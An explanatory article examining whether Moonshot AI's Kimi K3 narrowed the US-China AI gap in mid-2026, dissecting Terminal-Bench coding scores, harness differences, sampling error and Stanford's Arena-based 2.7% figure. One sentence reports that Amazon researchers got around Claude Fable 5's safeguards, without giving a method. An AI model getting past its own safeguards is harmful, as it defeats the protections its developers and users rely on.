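# Kimi K3 and the measured gap between US and Chinese AI models in August 2026

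## What Kimi K3 is and what was claimed about it in August 2026

Kimi K3 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word or piece of a word after another. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched it in July 2026, and in August journalists and investment writers cited it as evidence that China had nearly caught up with the United States in artificial intelligence. Much of the claim rested on two figures. Bloomberg Businessweek published a ranking of coding scores in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 89.5%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 89.1% and K3 had 85%. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one.

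The coding scores and Stanford's 2.7% measure different things. Each coding score is the percentage of a set of programming tasks that a model got right. Stanford's figure comes from ratings based on people's blind choices between two models' answers, and it describes March 2026, before K3 existed. K3 scores 4.5 percentage points below Sol on the coding tasks (85 versus 89.5), but comparing that difference with Stanford's 2.7% can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

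### The model and its release

Moonshot AI said in its launch post of 16 July, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model produces. The largest Chinese models until then, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each had 1.6 trillion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

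K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Most of the parameters sit in 896 separate sub-networks, and a routing step selects 16 of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 104 billion parameters as active per token, a little under 4% of the total. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active part largely determines how much computing each token requires, so a company can serve a very large model without running all of it for every token. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that shook financial markets in January 2025, used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). K3 is about four times as large and uses nearly three times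 as many parameters per token.

K3's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, is 1,048,576 tokens, enough for several long books. The model also accepts images.

For the first eleven days, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's apps and paid API. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had promised to meet. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files total 1.56 terabytes. Few people own a machine that can run the model, for which Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 AI chips.

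The release made K3 an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. In *Two Loops* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, reserves "open-source" for models whose developers also release their code and training data. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, stays on its developer's servers, and customers can use it only through the developer's interface. Much of the coverage called K3 open-source, including Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) and Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). But Lv's list of what Moonshot published on 27 July consists of the weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, with no training data. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate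 term, and Moonshot uses it in the model card.

### The American models on the other side

Moonshot compared K3 with four American models and one Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, was the easiest of the three to beat. According to Axios' launch-day report, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), it had been at the frontier "just weeks ago". Anthropic had since overtaken it with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. In Fable's first weeks, researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards, and the US government temporarily put export controls on it (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Fable was available again by K3's launch, and Gordon called it the most advanced widely available model.

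The government told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first, so GPT-5.6 Sol came out as a preview before its general release. Moonshot's launch post cites separate OpenAI pages for the preview and the release, so both came before 16 July.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after K3, so it appears in the August coding scores but not in Moonshot's table. The July and August comparisons therefore set K3 against different American models, even when they use the same test.

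All of these count as frontier models, meaning the most capable models available at a given date. Anthropic built Fable 5 on a model called Mythos 5, which it lets only a small number of enterprises use, and Moonshot left Mythos out of its table. Laboratories in both countries may also have systems that they have shown to nobody. Comparing K3 with Fable 5 or Sol therefore covers only products that the public can use, not everything each country's laboratories have built.

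### What Moonshot itself claimed

Moonshot said in its launch post that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", which it named as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a list of limitations, the company also acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" with the same two models. These admissions deserve more weight than a boast would, because a company that picks its own tests has every reason to make its product look good.

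The post's evidence was a table of 35 benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 results, ahead of Sol on 19 and ahead of Fable 5 on 12.

Moonshot itself says K3 trails Sol, yet K3 wins more of the lines than it loses. Sol has a score on 34 of the 35 lines, and K3 wins 19 of them, ties one and loses 14. But three of K3's wins are by 0.2 points or less, and if those were reversed, Sol would lead by 17 to 16. The count also gives a test that Moonshot wrote itself the same weight as an established public one. It therefore supports little more than that K3 and Sol were close on the tests Moonshot chose, while Fable 5 was ahead of K3 more often than not.

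The models also often ran in different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, such as a command line and a file system, and runs it through a task. On most of the coding benchmarks, K3 ran in Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code. Where Moonshot tested the American models itself, it ran Anthropic's in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex. It took many of the remaining scores from public leaderboards. The results therefore did not come from identical conditions, as The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* points out.

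It is hard to say in general how much the choice of harness affects scores, but the model card reports K3's results on two benchmarks that were each run in two harnesses. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code, Moonshot's own harness, and 67.3 in the simpler mini-SWE-agent. On Moonshot's in-house Kimi Code Bench, it scored 72.9 in Kimi Code and 73.7 in Claude Code. Both differences are under a point, but two comparisons with one model are weak evidence, and other models' scores may vary more between harnesses.

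Safety filters look like the bigger distortion. When a request violates Fable 5's usage policy, Claude Code passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8, which Moonshot's tables label "with fallback". On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35, but Fable fell back on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered its score. K3 also beat Sol by 8.1 points on Kimi Code Bench, which includes cybersecurity problems, but Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks (12.5%). At least part of that lead may reflect what OpenAI lets its product do, which makes it weaker evidence that K3 is the more capable programmer.

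Outside testers published their first results within a day or so and disagreed about whether K3 was better than Sol. Reuters reported that the testing company Vals AI ranked K3 second overall, behind Fable 5 and ahead of Sol. Artificial Analysis placed it behind both, about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, K3 ranked first for building web interfaces, ahead of every leading American model, and tied with Sol in the broader text ranking.

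### From the launch to the August claim

The idea that K3 had closed the gap began before August. It was paired with Stanford's 2.7% figure about five weeks after Moonshot's more cautious wording.

- **16 July.** Moonshot launches K3, just as the World Artificial Intelligence Conference is about to open in Shanghai. Reuters dates the launch to 17 July.
- **17 July.** The strongest version of the claim appears in a headline, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article beneath it is milder and mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic are already building GPT 6 and Claude Opus 5, which "could restore some distance at the frontier".
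- **23 July.** Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, puts China within 6% of the United States on leading benchmarks, down from 9% a month earlier, as reported in The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The 6% is for June, so K3 plays no part in it, and it is a separate figure from both the coding scores and Stanford's 2.7%.
- **24 July.** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.
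- **27 July.** Moonshot publishes K3's weights.
- **4 August.** A Bloomberg report on the run of Chinese launches, from Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Z.ai as well as Moonshot, reaches Indian readers as Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* (2026).
- **About 20 August.** Bloomberg Businessweek publishes the analysis with the coding scores. The summary that evening in Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) includes the point that the top American systems still lead on benchmarks.
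- **24 August.** The analysis, K3 and the 2.7% appear together in a single newspaper article.

K3 drew much of its attention because of its price. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with the $50 Anthropic charged for Fable 5, though $15 was expensive by Chinese standards.

星島日報's *AI競賽差距縮至2.7% 轉向「比成本」* (2026), roughly "AI race gap narrows to 2.7%, shifts to 'competing on cost'", appeared on 24 August in the American edition of Sing Tao Daily, a Chinese-language newspaper. It begins with Bloomberg's analysis and gives K3 60 points against Fable 5's 62 on a combined index from Artificial Analysis. It then gives Stanford's 2.7% figure, correctly dated "as of March 2026", and two sentences later returns to K3 and the reasons for the market's interest in it. None of these sentences is false, but the headline omits the date, and someone who read it in late August, with K3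 in the news, would naturally take 2.7% for the gap between K3 and the best American model.

Stanford published the 2.7% figure on 14 April, three months before K3's launch. It describes the lead of Claude Opus 4.6, which stood 39 rating points above the best model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Shows US-China AI Gap Has Collapsed to 2.7%* (Batycka, 2026). Moonshot made neither model, and neither is among the three whose coding scores circulated in August. K3 became a new example for a claim already in the Stanford report, that the gap had "effectively closed". Business Today repeated that phrase in April in *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026).

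The Sing Tao article ends more cautiously than it begins, concluding that China has not won the race and the United States has not lost its lead. Other accounts of Bloomberg's analysis omit the Stanford figure. *China is rapidly closing the gap with the US in artificial intelligence*, a summary on a Ukrainian website, relies on the coding scores, prices and usage. The coding scores, at least, are K3's own. Bloomberg presented them as results on what the summary calls "practical programming tasks". Vested Finance's *The US-China AI race is getting much closer*, a post on an investors' forum, identifies the test as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

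## The Businessweek coding scores: a gap in percentage points

K3's 85% is its score on a single coding test, not an overall mark. Bloomberg Businessweek printed it in a feature that also compared models on logical reasoning, financial tasks and image generation, according to *China is rapidly closing the gap with the US in artificial intelligence*. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of the feature, mentions the coding, finance and image rankings but gives no scores for them. CNC TV Granma, like the Ukrainian summary, repeats scores only from the coding chart. The feature's other findings therefore played little part in the claim that spread in August.

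The chart lists ten models, and the summaries include four of the scores. Sol and Opus 5 took the first two places. K3 came sixth, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, the only other Chinese model in the top ten, scored 81.3%. The five models ahead of K3 were therefore all from outside China, and three of them scored somewhere between 85% and 89.1%.

### The test behind the chart

Vested Finance named the test as Terminal-Bench 2.1, which gives a model a computer's command line and a job to finish there, such as repairing a program or configuring a server. An attempt counts as a success only if the result passes every automated check.

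The scores support that identification. Vals AI, which worked with Bloomberg on another part of the feature, also runs Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard* gives results to two decimal places, which is precise enough to work out how many attempts each model made. Sol's 85.77% is 229 successes out of 267 attempts, K3's 80.90% is 216, and the other leading scores also correspond to whole numbers out of 267. That total is three attempts at each of 89 tasks, the number of tasks in the benchmark's previous version.

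All four of the known scores in Bloomberg's chart fit the same pattern:

- GPT-5.6 Sol: 239 of 267, or 89.5%
- Claude Opus 5: 238 of 267, or 89.1%
- Kimi K3: 227 of 267, or 85.0%
- Qwen 3.8 Max: 217 of 267, or 81.3%

Only about a quarter of one-decimal percentages can come from 267 attempts, so four scores would all match by chance about once in 200 times. The chart almost certainly shows Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three attempts per task. If so, Sol placed first by succeeding on one more attempt than Opus 5.

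Vals AI probably did not produce the chart's scores, though, because its own leaderboard puts Sol, Opus 5 and K3 each roughly four points lower. Artificial Analysis is a more likely source. Moonshot AI credits that company with the Terminal-Bench scores it quotes for Claude Fable 5 (88.0%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (84.6%), and both again correspond to whole numbers out of 267. Both scores would also fit the chart, with Fable 5 among the five models ahead of K3 and Opus 4.8 just behind it. The summaries of the feature don't name the tester, so this is an inference from the scores.

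### Points, percentages and failures

Sol's lead of 4.5 percentage points is the difference between its score of 89.5% and K3's 85%. In relative terms, K3 completed 5% fewer attempts than Sol, because 85 divided by 89.5 is 0.95. K3 failed about 43% more often than Sol, in 15% of attempts (40) compared with 10.5% (28).

All of these describe the same results, so a writer can make the gap look small or large by choosing among them. The failure ratio is worth reporting when scores are high. Two models that score 98% and 99% are only one point apart, but the first leaves its users twice as many failures to fix.

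The gap matters even more when someone gives each model ten tasks in a row and needs all ten done. If each task is about as hard as the benchmark's average and the failures are independent, Sol completes all ten about 33% of the time (0.895^10) and K3 about 20% of the time. The 4.5-point gap on a single task grows to about 13 points over the ten tasks.

But the 43% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 40 failures by K3 and 28 by Sol. If we treat all 267 attempts by each model as independent, the 95% range for the ratio runs from K3 failing about 10% less often than Sol to more than twice as often.

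Faulty tasks would distort the ratio too. If five of the 89 tasks had broken checks that no model could pass, they would add 15 failures to each model's count. Without those failures, Sol would have 13 and K3 would have 25, nearly twice as many, but the gap in successful attempts would still be 12.

### How much of the gap could be luck

A model's score usually changes slightly when the same test is repeated, and it would probably change more if the test used other tasks of the same kind. The standard error estimates the typical size of such changes. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference between the scores of two models tested on separate samples of tasks, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

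The scores of 89.5% and 85% differ by 4.5 points. With 89 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 5.0 points. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference should be about twice its standard error before we rule out luck, and this one is smaller than its standard error.

That calculation overstates the uncertainty in two ways. First, it ignores that each model tried each task three times. If all 267 attempts were independent, the standard error would fall to 2.9 points. They aren't, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again, so repeating tasks helps less than adding new ones would. Allowing for the repeats, the standard error is somewhere between 2.9 and 5.0 points.

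Both models faced the same tasks, but the calculation also treats the models as if they had faced different ones. Sharing tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, because a task that is easy or hard for every good model affects both scores equally. The gap between the scores depends only on the tasks that one model passed and the other failed.

On Vals AI's *Vals-Smith / apache / spark*, for example, a set of 58 coding tasks named after the data-processing software Apache Spark, Sol solved 49 tasks and Fable 5 solved 48. Between them they solved 54, so both must have solved 43. Sol alone solved six, Fable 5 alone solved five, and neither solved the other four. The one-task difference in their scores comes from the 11 tasks that only one of them solved.

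The two models disagreed on only 11 tasks, compared with about 16 expected if their results had been unrelated. This reduces the standard error of the difference from 6.9 points to 5.7. (The formula is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of tasks that only one of the models solved.) Sol's 1.7-point lead is smaller than either standard error, so the result is effectively a tie.

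The same reasoning applies to the gap between K3 and Sol, which is 12 attempts over three rounds, or an average of four tasks per round. In the most favorable case for Sol, K3 failed everything Sol failed, plus four more tasks. The standard error for a single round would then be 2.2 points, and the gap would be about twice that. Even then, the gap would depend on four tasks that all went the same way, and four coin tosses all come up heads one time in 16. If K3 and Sol disagreed as often as Sol and Fable did on the Spark tasks, the standard error would be about 4.6 points, roughly as large as the gap. Bloomberg's chart gives only totals, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

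Testers' published margins also don't all cover the same kind of chance variation. Vals AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, its page on an older Moonshot model, gives a margin of ±5.15 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is about one standard error for a model that solves 40% of 89 tasks. The margins are smaller on SWE-bench (±2.19) and LiveCodeBench (±1.16), two coding tests with many more problems. Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard, whose rules call for five attempts per task, gives margins of about ±2.0 to ±2.5 for its leading entries. Those look too small to include variation from the choice of tasks, and probably measure only how much a model's score varies when it repeats the same 89.

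If so, three attempts instead of five would widen the margin of error to nearly 3 points for each score and about 4 for the difference between two. The 4.5-point gap is just outside that, so Sol is fairly likely to be better than K3 on these 89 tasks. It is less certain that Sol would be better by a similar amount on another 89.

### The same benchmark with other testers

The gap between K3 and Sol is different in other published runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Moonshot AI's model card shows them almost level, while Vals AI's leaderboard shows a gap slightly larger than Bloomberg's.

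| Where the scores appear | K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap in points | K3's extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's table | 88.3% | 88.8% | 0.5 | 4% |
| Businessweek's chart | 85.0% | 89.5% | 4.5 | 43% |
| Vals AI's leaderboard | 80.9% | 85.8% | 4.9 | 34% |

Moonshot's half-point gap is the weakest comparison of the three because each company tested its own model in its own software. Moonshot ran K3 in Kimi Code, and OpenAI ran Sol in Codex. However, Moonshot says it quoted the best score it found for each rival in any harness.

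Vals AI ran both models in Terminus 2, a harness from Terminal-Bench's developers. Sol finished 13 attempts ahead out of 267, compared with 12 in the chart. If the chart comes from a separate run, as the different scores suggest, the gap has appeared twice at nearly the same size, which makes it less likely that Sol just had a lucky run. The repeat doesn't show whether the choice of tasks favored Sol, since both runs used the same ones.

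The choice of harness can change a model's score by as much as the gap between K3 and Sol. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's harness and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a difference of 5.2 points. Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports a similar difference for GPT-5.5, which scores 88.0% according to OpenAI and between 81% and 83% in the simpler mini-SWE-agent.

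The same model can get very different scores in the same harness. Fable 5 in Terminus 2 scores 80.4% on the official leaderboard and 80.5% on Vals AI, but the Artificial Analysis score that Moonshot quotes is 88.0%, more than seven points higher.

Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 may explain part of the difference. R&D World notes that the fallback was used on 20.9% of attempts in Anthropic's own test of Fable 5, which produced a score of 84.3%. A tester who allows the fallback will presumably get a higher score than one who counts a refusal as a failure. Time limits and the amount of reasoning a tester allows could also matter.

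Scores from different testers should therefore not be compared. Moonshot made such a comparison on ProgramBench, another coding benchmark. K3's 77.8% came from Moonshot's own run in Kimi Code and Sol's 77.6% came from Vals AI, so the 0.2-point lead means nothing.

The order of K3 and Fable 5 is just as unsettled. Vals AI has K3 ahead by one attempt, 216 to 215. If Artificial Analysis did supply Bloomberg's chart, Fable 5 is ahead by eight attempts in that chart. According to El Financiero's text, K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model, which is a reasonable description on this benchmark. It would be less reasonable to say that K3 matched Sol, which beat it in all three sets of scores.

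### The coffee-shop experiment

Bloomberg also ran its own test with Vals AI. Seven models received the same instructions to build an online shop for a fictional coffee company, called "Brewberg" according to CNC TV Granma. El Financiero reports that Businessweek chose the models that performed best in July from Anthropic and the leading Chinese companies, and cheaper models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's entry was GPT-5.6 Luna, its budget model, so the test did not compare K3 with Sol. Alibaba's was Qwen 3.7 Max, an older model than the one in the coding chart.

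Most of the seven sites reached 100% functional accuracy, meaning that everything Vals AI checked on them worked, though some had design flaws. This is good evidence that several Chinese and American models can build a simple shop, but it can't show which of them is better at programming.

A test separates two models only where one passes and the other fails. If both get full marks, their scores are the same even if one could have built a site ten times as complicated and the other was at its limit. Chance can also hide a difference when there is only one task. Suppose one model could build such a site perfectly 95% of the time and another only 80% of the time. Both would succeed on a single try 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.80), and the result would be a tie.

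Vals AI makes a similar point about its own benchmarks, writing that a good one "has enough coverage that it exposes boundaries". It should include the hardest task a model can do and the easiest one it can't. The coffee shop test included neither. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is starting to have the same problem, and its developers have released a harder version. Terminal-Bench reports that the best models initially solved only about a third of the tasks in that version.

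The models did differ in cost. Fable 5 used $48.99 worth of tokens to build the site and K3 used $11.91, about a quarter as much. But Luna, OpenAI's budget model, used $4.35 and Qwen 3.7 Max used $4.08, so K3 cost nearly three times as much as Luna. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Chinese models are consistently cheaper than American ones. Each price also comes from building a single site, and a model that made a mistake along the way would have used more tokens.

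### A hundred websites instead of one

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) repeats this kind of job 100 times. Each time, a model has to build a working web application from only a description. The ideas come from popular consumer apps, start-up proposals and consulting projects. One is a small social network called Zeeter, where users post short messages and follow each other. When Tran and colleagues introduced the benchmark, the best models completed only 58% of the work.

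Every model works in the same harness, a modified version of OpenHands, and has up to five hours or 1,000 turns for each application. It can use a command line, a web browser, a database and test versions of payment and email services. According to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), an AI agent then runs 20 to 60 tests on each application by opening the finished site in a browser and using it as a person would, signing up, creating records and submitting forms. The application's score is the percentage of tests it passes, and the model's score is the average over all applications.

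K3 scores 68.5% on this benchmark, Opus 5 scores 70.4% and Fable 5 scores 75.3%. Vals AI's table has no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 and Fable 5 were level on Vals AI's run of Terminal-Bench, but here they are 6.8 percentage points apart. Opus 5's lead over K3 is 1.9 points here, compared with 3.7 on Terminal-Bench. Models with these scores could take part in the coffee shop experiment, and most of the sites in it worked perfectly, which suggests that the coffee shop was an easy task.

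The differences are again small compared with the likely error. Vals AI's *Kimi K2.6* (2026) gives a margin of ±4.91 points for that earlier Moonshot model's score of 37.89%. If K3 and Opus 5 have similar margins, the 1.9-point gap between them is not meaningful. Fable 5's lead is larger but still uncertain. Because all the models faced the same specifications, the comparison should be somewhat more precise than the separate margins suggest.

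The models differed much more in time and cost than in score. K3 averaged 17 minutes and $10.01 per application, compared with 88 minutes and $33.88 for Opus 5 and 62 minutes and $41.71 for Fable 5. Fable 5 cost about four times as much as K3, as it did for the coffee shop, but this figure is an average over many applications.

These percentages depend on the grading rule as well as on the models. Until November 2026, an application passed a test if it completed 90% of the steps. Vals AI then raised the threshold to 100%, added a second AI judge to review each failure, and regraded the applications that the models had already built. All the models' scores fell. A comparison of K3's score from before the change with a rival's score from after it would therefore show a gap caused partly by the change in grading.

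Sol or Fable 5 solved every Spark task that any model in the test solved, so K3 solved none that both of them had failed. This is consistent with K3 being a strong coding model that works within the range of the American leaders. K3 compares less well on the Vals Index, a single score that combines several of Vals AI's tests. It had 50.3% on 6 October, against 68.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. But Argon was a newer model, and Vals AI had published its evaluation of Argon only on 30 September, so the 18.6-point gap is weak evidence of where K3 stood in August.

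## The Stanford 2.7% figure: a gap in Arena ratings

Stanford's 2.7% figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, which the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI published in April. It is based on ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, whereas Terminal-Bench uses automated checks to decide whether a model has completed a task. In March 2026, four months before K3's launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503, and the highest-rated Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

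Opus 4.6 was not the only American model ahead of ByteDance's. The best models from xAI, Google and OpenAI had 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481.

### From votes to ratings

Arena's voters write their own requests, then pick the better of two answers or call it a tie. The models' names appear only after they vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes made after the names appear don't affect the rankings.

Arena began in 2023 with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo updates ratings after each game, so recent games count for more, which suits players whose skill changes over time. Most AI models don't change after release, so in December 2023 Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that considers all the votes together, regardless of order, and finds the ratings that best predict them.

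In both systems the prediction depends on the difference between two ratings, as Arena explained in its first post. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, then

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. A 39-point lead means a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 55.6%. If nobody declared a tie, voters would choose Opus 4.6 over Dola-Seed about 56 times in 100.

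Voters sometimes declare ties, and Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss. If a third of the comparisons between these two models were ties, the 55.6% would consist of 39% outright wins plus half of the ties, and Opus 4.6 would win about 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. Arena also publishes a version of its text ranking that excludes ties, and the ratings in that version are further apart. In November 2026, first and tenth place were 36 points apart in that version and 29 points apart in the standard one. Arena's treatment of ties can therefore change a gap by about a quarter without any change in the models' answers.

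### Why the percentage has no fixed meaning

The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding the same number to every rating changes none of the predictions. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) calls this property shift-invariance. The votes determine how far apart two models are, but not where the scale starts, which has to be chosen. Arena multiplies its raw estimates by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, and describes this as "a purely cosmetic transformation".

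A percentage, however, depends on where the scale starts:

| Added to every rating | Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 | Gap in points | Gap as a percentage | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 55.6% |
| 0 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| +1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 39 | 1.6% | 55.6% |

Temperatures have the same problem. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, and in Fahrenheit those days are 68 and 50 degrees.

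Arena's own software has produced ratings at a lower level than those in the AI Index. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's post introducing its ranking code, includes a sample run on votes that Arena released in July 2025. The run gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,124 points and the best Chinese model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, 1,074. That lead of about 50 points is 4.6% of the lower rating. In the AI Index, Opus 4.6 leads Z.ai's GLM-5 by 49 points, or 3.4%. Both leads predict a 57% win rate for the higher-rated model, but the first is a third larger as a percentage.

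A model's Arena rating can also change even if the model stays the same. Arena rated the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,201 when it switched to Bradley–Terry. The 2026 Index gives 1,322 for OpenAI's top model of early 2023, which was that same version. A 39-point gap would be a larger percentage on the older scale.

The gap is therefore better described as 39 points, or a win rate of about 56% for the American model, than as 2.7%. The percentage doesn't mean that Chinese models are 97.3% as good as American ones, or that they need to improve by 2.7% to catch up.

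### The gap's history in the same unit

The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap was "between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points" in May 2023 and then gave the 39 Arena points for March 2026. Readers would naturally take these as two measurements of the same thing, but the earlier figures are differences in accuracy on tests with right answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) dates them to the end of 2023, not May:

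| Benchmark | What it tests | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |

The later figure comparable to 17.5 is therefore 0.3, not 2.7. The range reported in the press also leaves out MMMU, which had the smallest gap of the four tests in 2023 and the largest a year later. Most of the narrowing on these tests had happened by the end of 2024, more than a year before Stanford took its Arena ratings.

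The 2026 Index describes the American lead in 2023 as substantial without giving a number, but its other figures imply a lead of at least 174 Arena points in May 2023. GPT-4 was then 174 points ahead of Vicuna-13B, the best open-weight model. The top Chinese model in Stanford's chart at that time, ChatGLM-6B, was also open-weight, so its rating can't have been higher than Vicuna's.

| Date | Lead of the best US model | Expected win rate |
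|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | at least 174 points | at least 73% |
| February 2025 | 5 points | 51% |
| March 2026 | 39 points | 56% |

On this measure, Chinese models caught up almost completely between 2023 and early 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model. The gap had widened again by March 2026. Stanford's phrase "effectively closed" describes the change since 2023 better than it describes the most recent year, although the Index also notes that the gap fluctuated.

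The February 2025 figure is uncertain. A chart from the previous year's Index, described in The Decoder's *AI Index 2025 documents continued growth in AI capabilities and adoption*, puts American models at 1,385 and Chinese models at 1,362 in the same month, a lead of 23 points instead of 5. A uniform shift in ratings can't explain the difference, because it would leave the gap unchanged. The 2026 edition uses ratings that Arena has corrected for the style of the answers, which may account for part of the difference. If 23 is the better figure, the gap grew by 16 points in the following year rather than 34.

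### The gap between closed and open-weight models

The same chapter of the Index compares the best closed model with the best open-weight one, which is the more direct comparison for K3. In March 2026 these were Opus 4.6, rated 1,503, and GLM-5, rated 1,454. Stanford reports the 49-point gap as 3.3% in the chapter's highlights and 3.4% in the text, probably because the two figures divide by the higher and lower rating, respectively. The 2.7% gap between the United States and China uses the lower rating, and dividing by the higher one would have given 2.6%.

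Open-weight models had been closer in August 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 was 7 points (0.5%) behind the best closed model. Stanford HAI attributes the wider gap since then to new closed models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

GLM-5 is also Chinese, so both comparisons are between a Chinese model and Opus 4.6. ByteDance's closed model was 10 points above GLM-5, so even before K3, China's best open-weight model nearly matched its best closed one on Arena.

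### K3 in the front-end ranking

Arena publishes separate rankings for different kinds of work, and K3 did best in front-end coding, where models build the visible part of a website or app. It took first place on 16 July with 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. K3's predecessor had ranked 18th.

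By Arena's formula, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means winning about 57% of comparisons, and its 61-point lead over Sol means winning about 59%. These leads are slightly larger than Opus 4.6's lead over Dola-Seed in March, but this time the Chinese model is ahead. They are a large part of the reason for the Axios headline that China had "erased" America's lead, because the article's only test results for K3 came from Arena.

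K3's launch-day score held up well. The model had 1,682 points in late July, according to 0dev's *Kimi K3 (Max) Claims Top Spot Among Open-Weight Models*.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that on 12 July Arena discarded the coding votes for Fable 5 from before 1 July, so Fable's score on K3's launch day came from only about two weeks of voting. The log records only one Sol entry in the coding ranking before K3's launch, and it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Voters who compared K3 with Sol were therefore judging Codex as well as the model.

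Claude Opus 5 joined the coding ranking only on 27 July, so K3 did not have to beat it for first place at launch.

### K3 in the text ranking

Stanford took the 2.7% from the text ranking, which covers ordinary chat along with writing, mathematics and programming questions. K3 entered this ranking in the top ten, and Axios reported that it was ahead of the standard version of Opus 4.8 on launch day. In the week of 20 July, K3 was 11th with 1,485 points, while Fable 5 led with 1,508, according to 0dev's *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* (2026).

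That 23-point gap is the closest equivalent to Stanford's figure at the time of the K3 claims. It implies that voters would prefer Fable 5 in about 53% of comparisons. The gap is 1.5% of K3's rating, so by Stanford's measure it was smaller in late July than the 2.7% that newspapers were still quoting in August.

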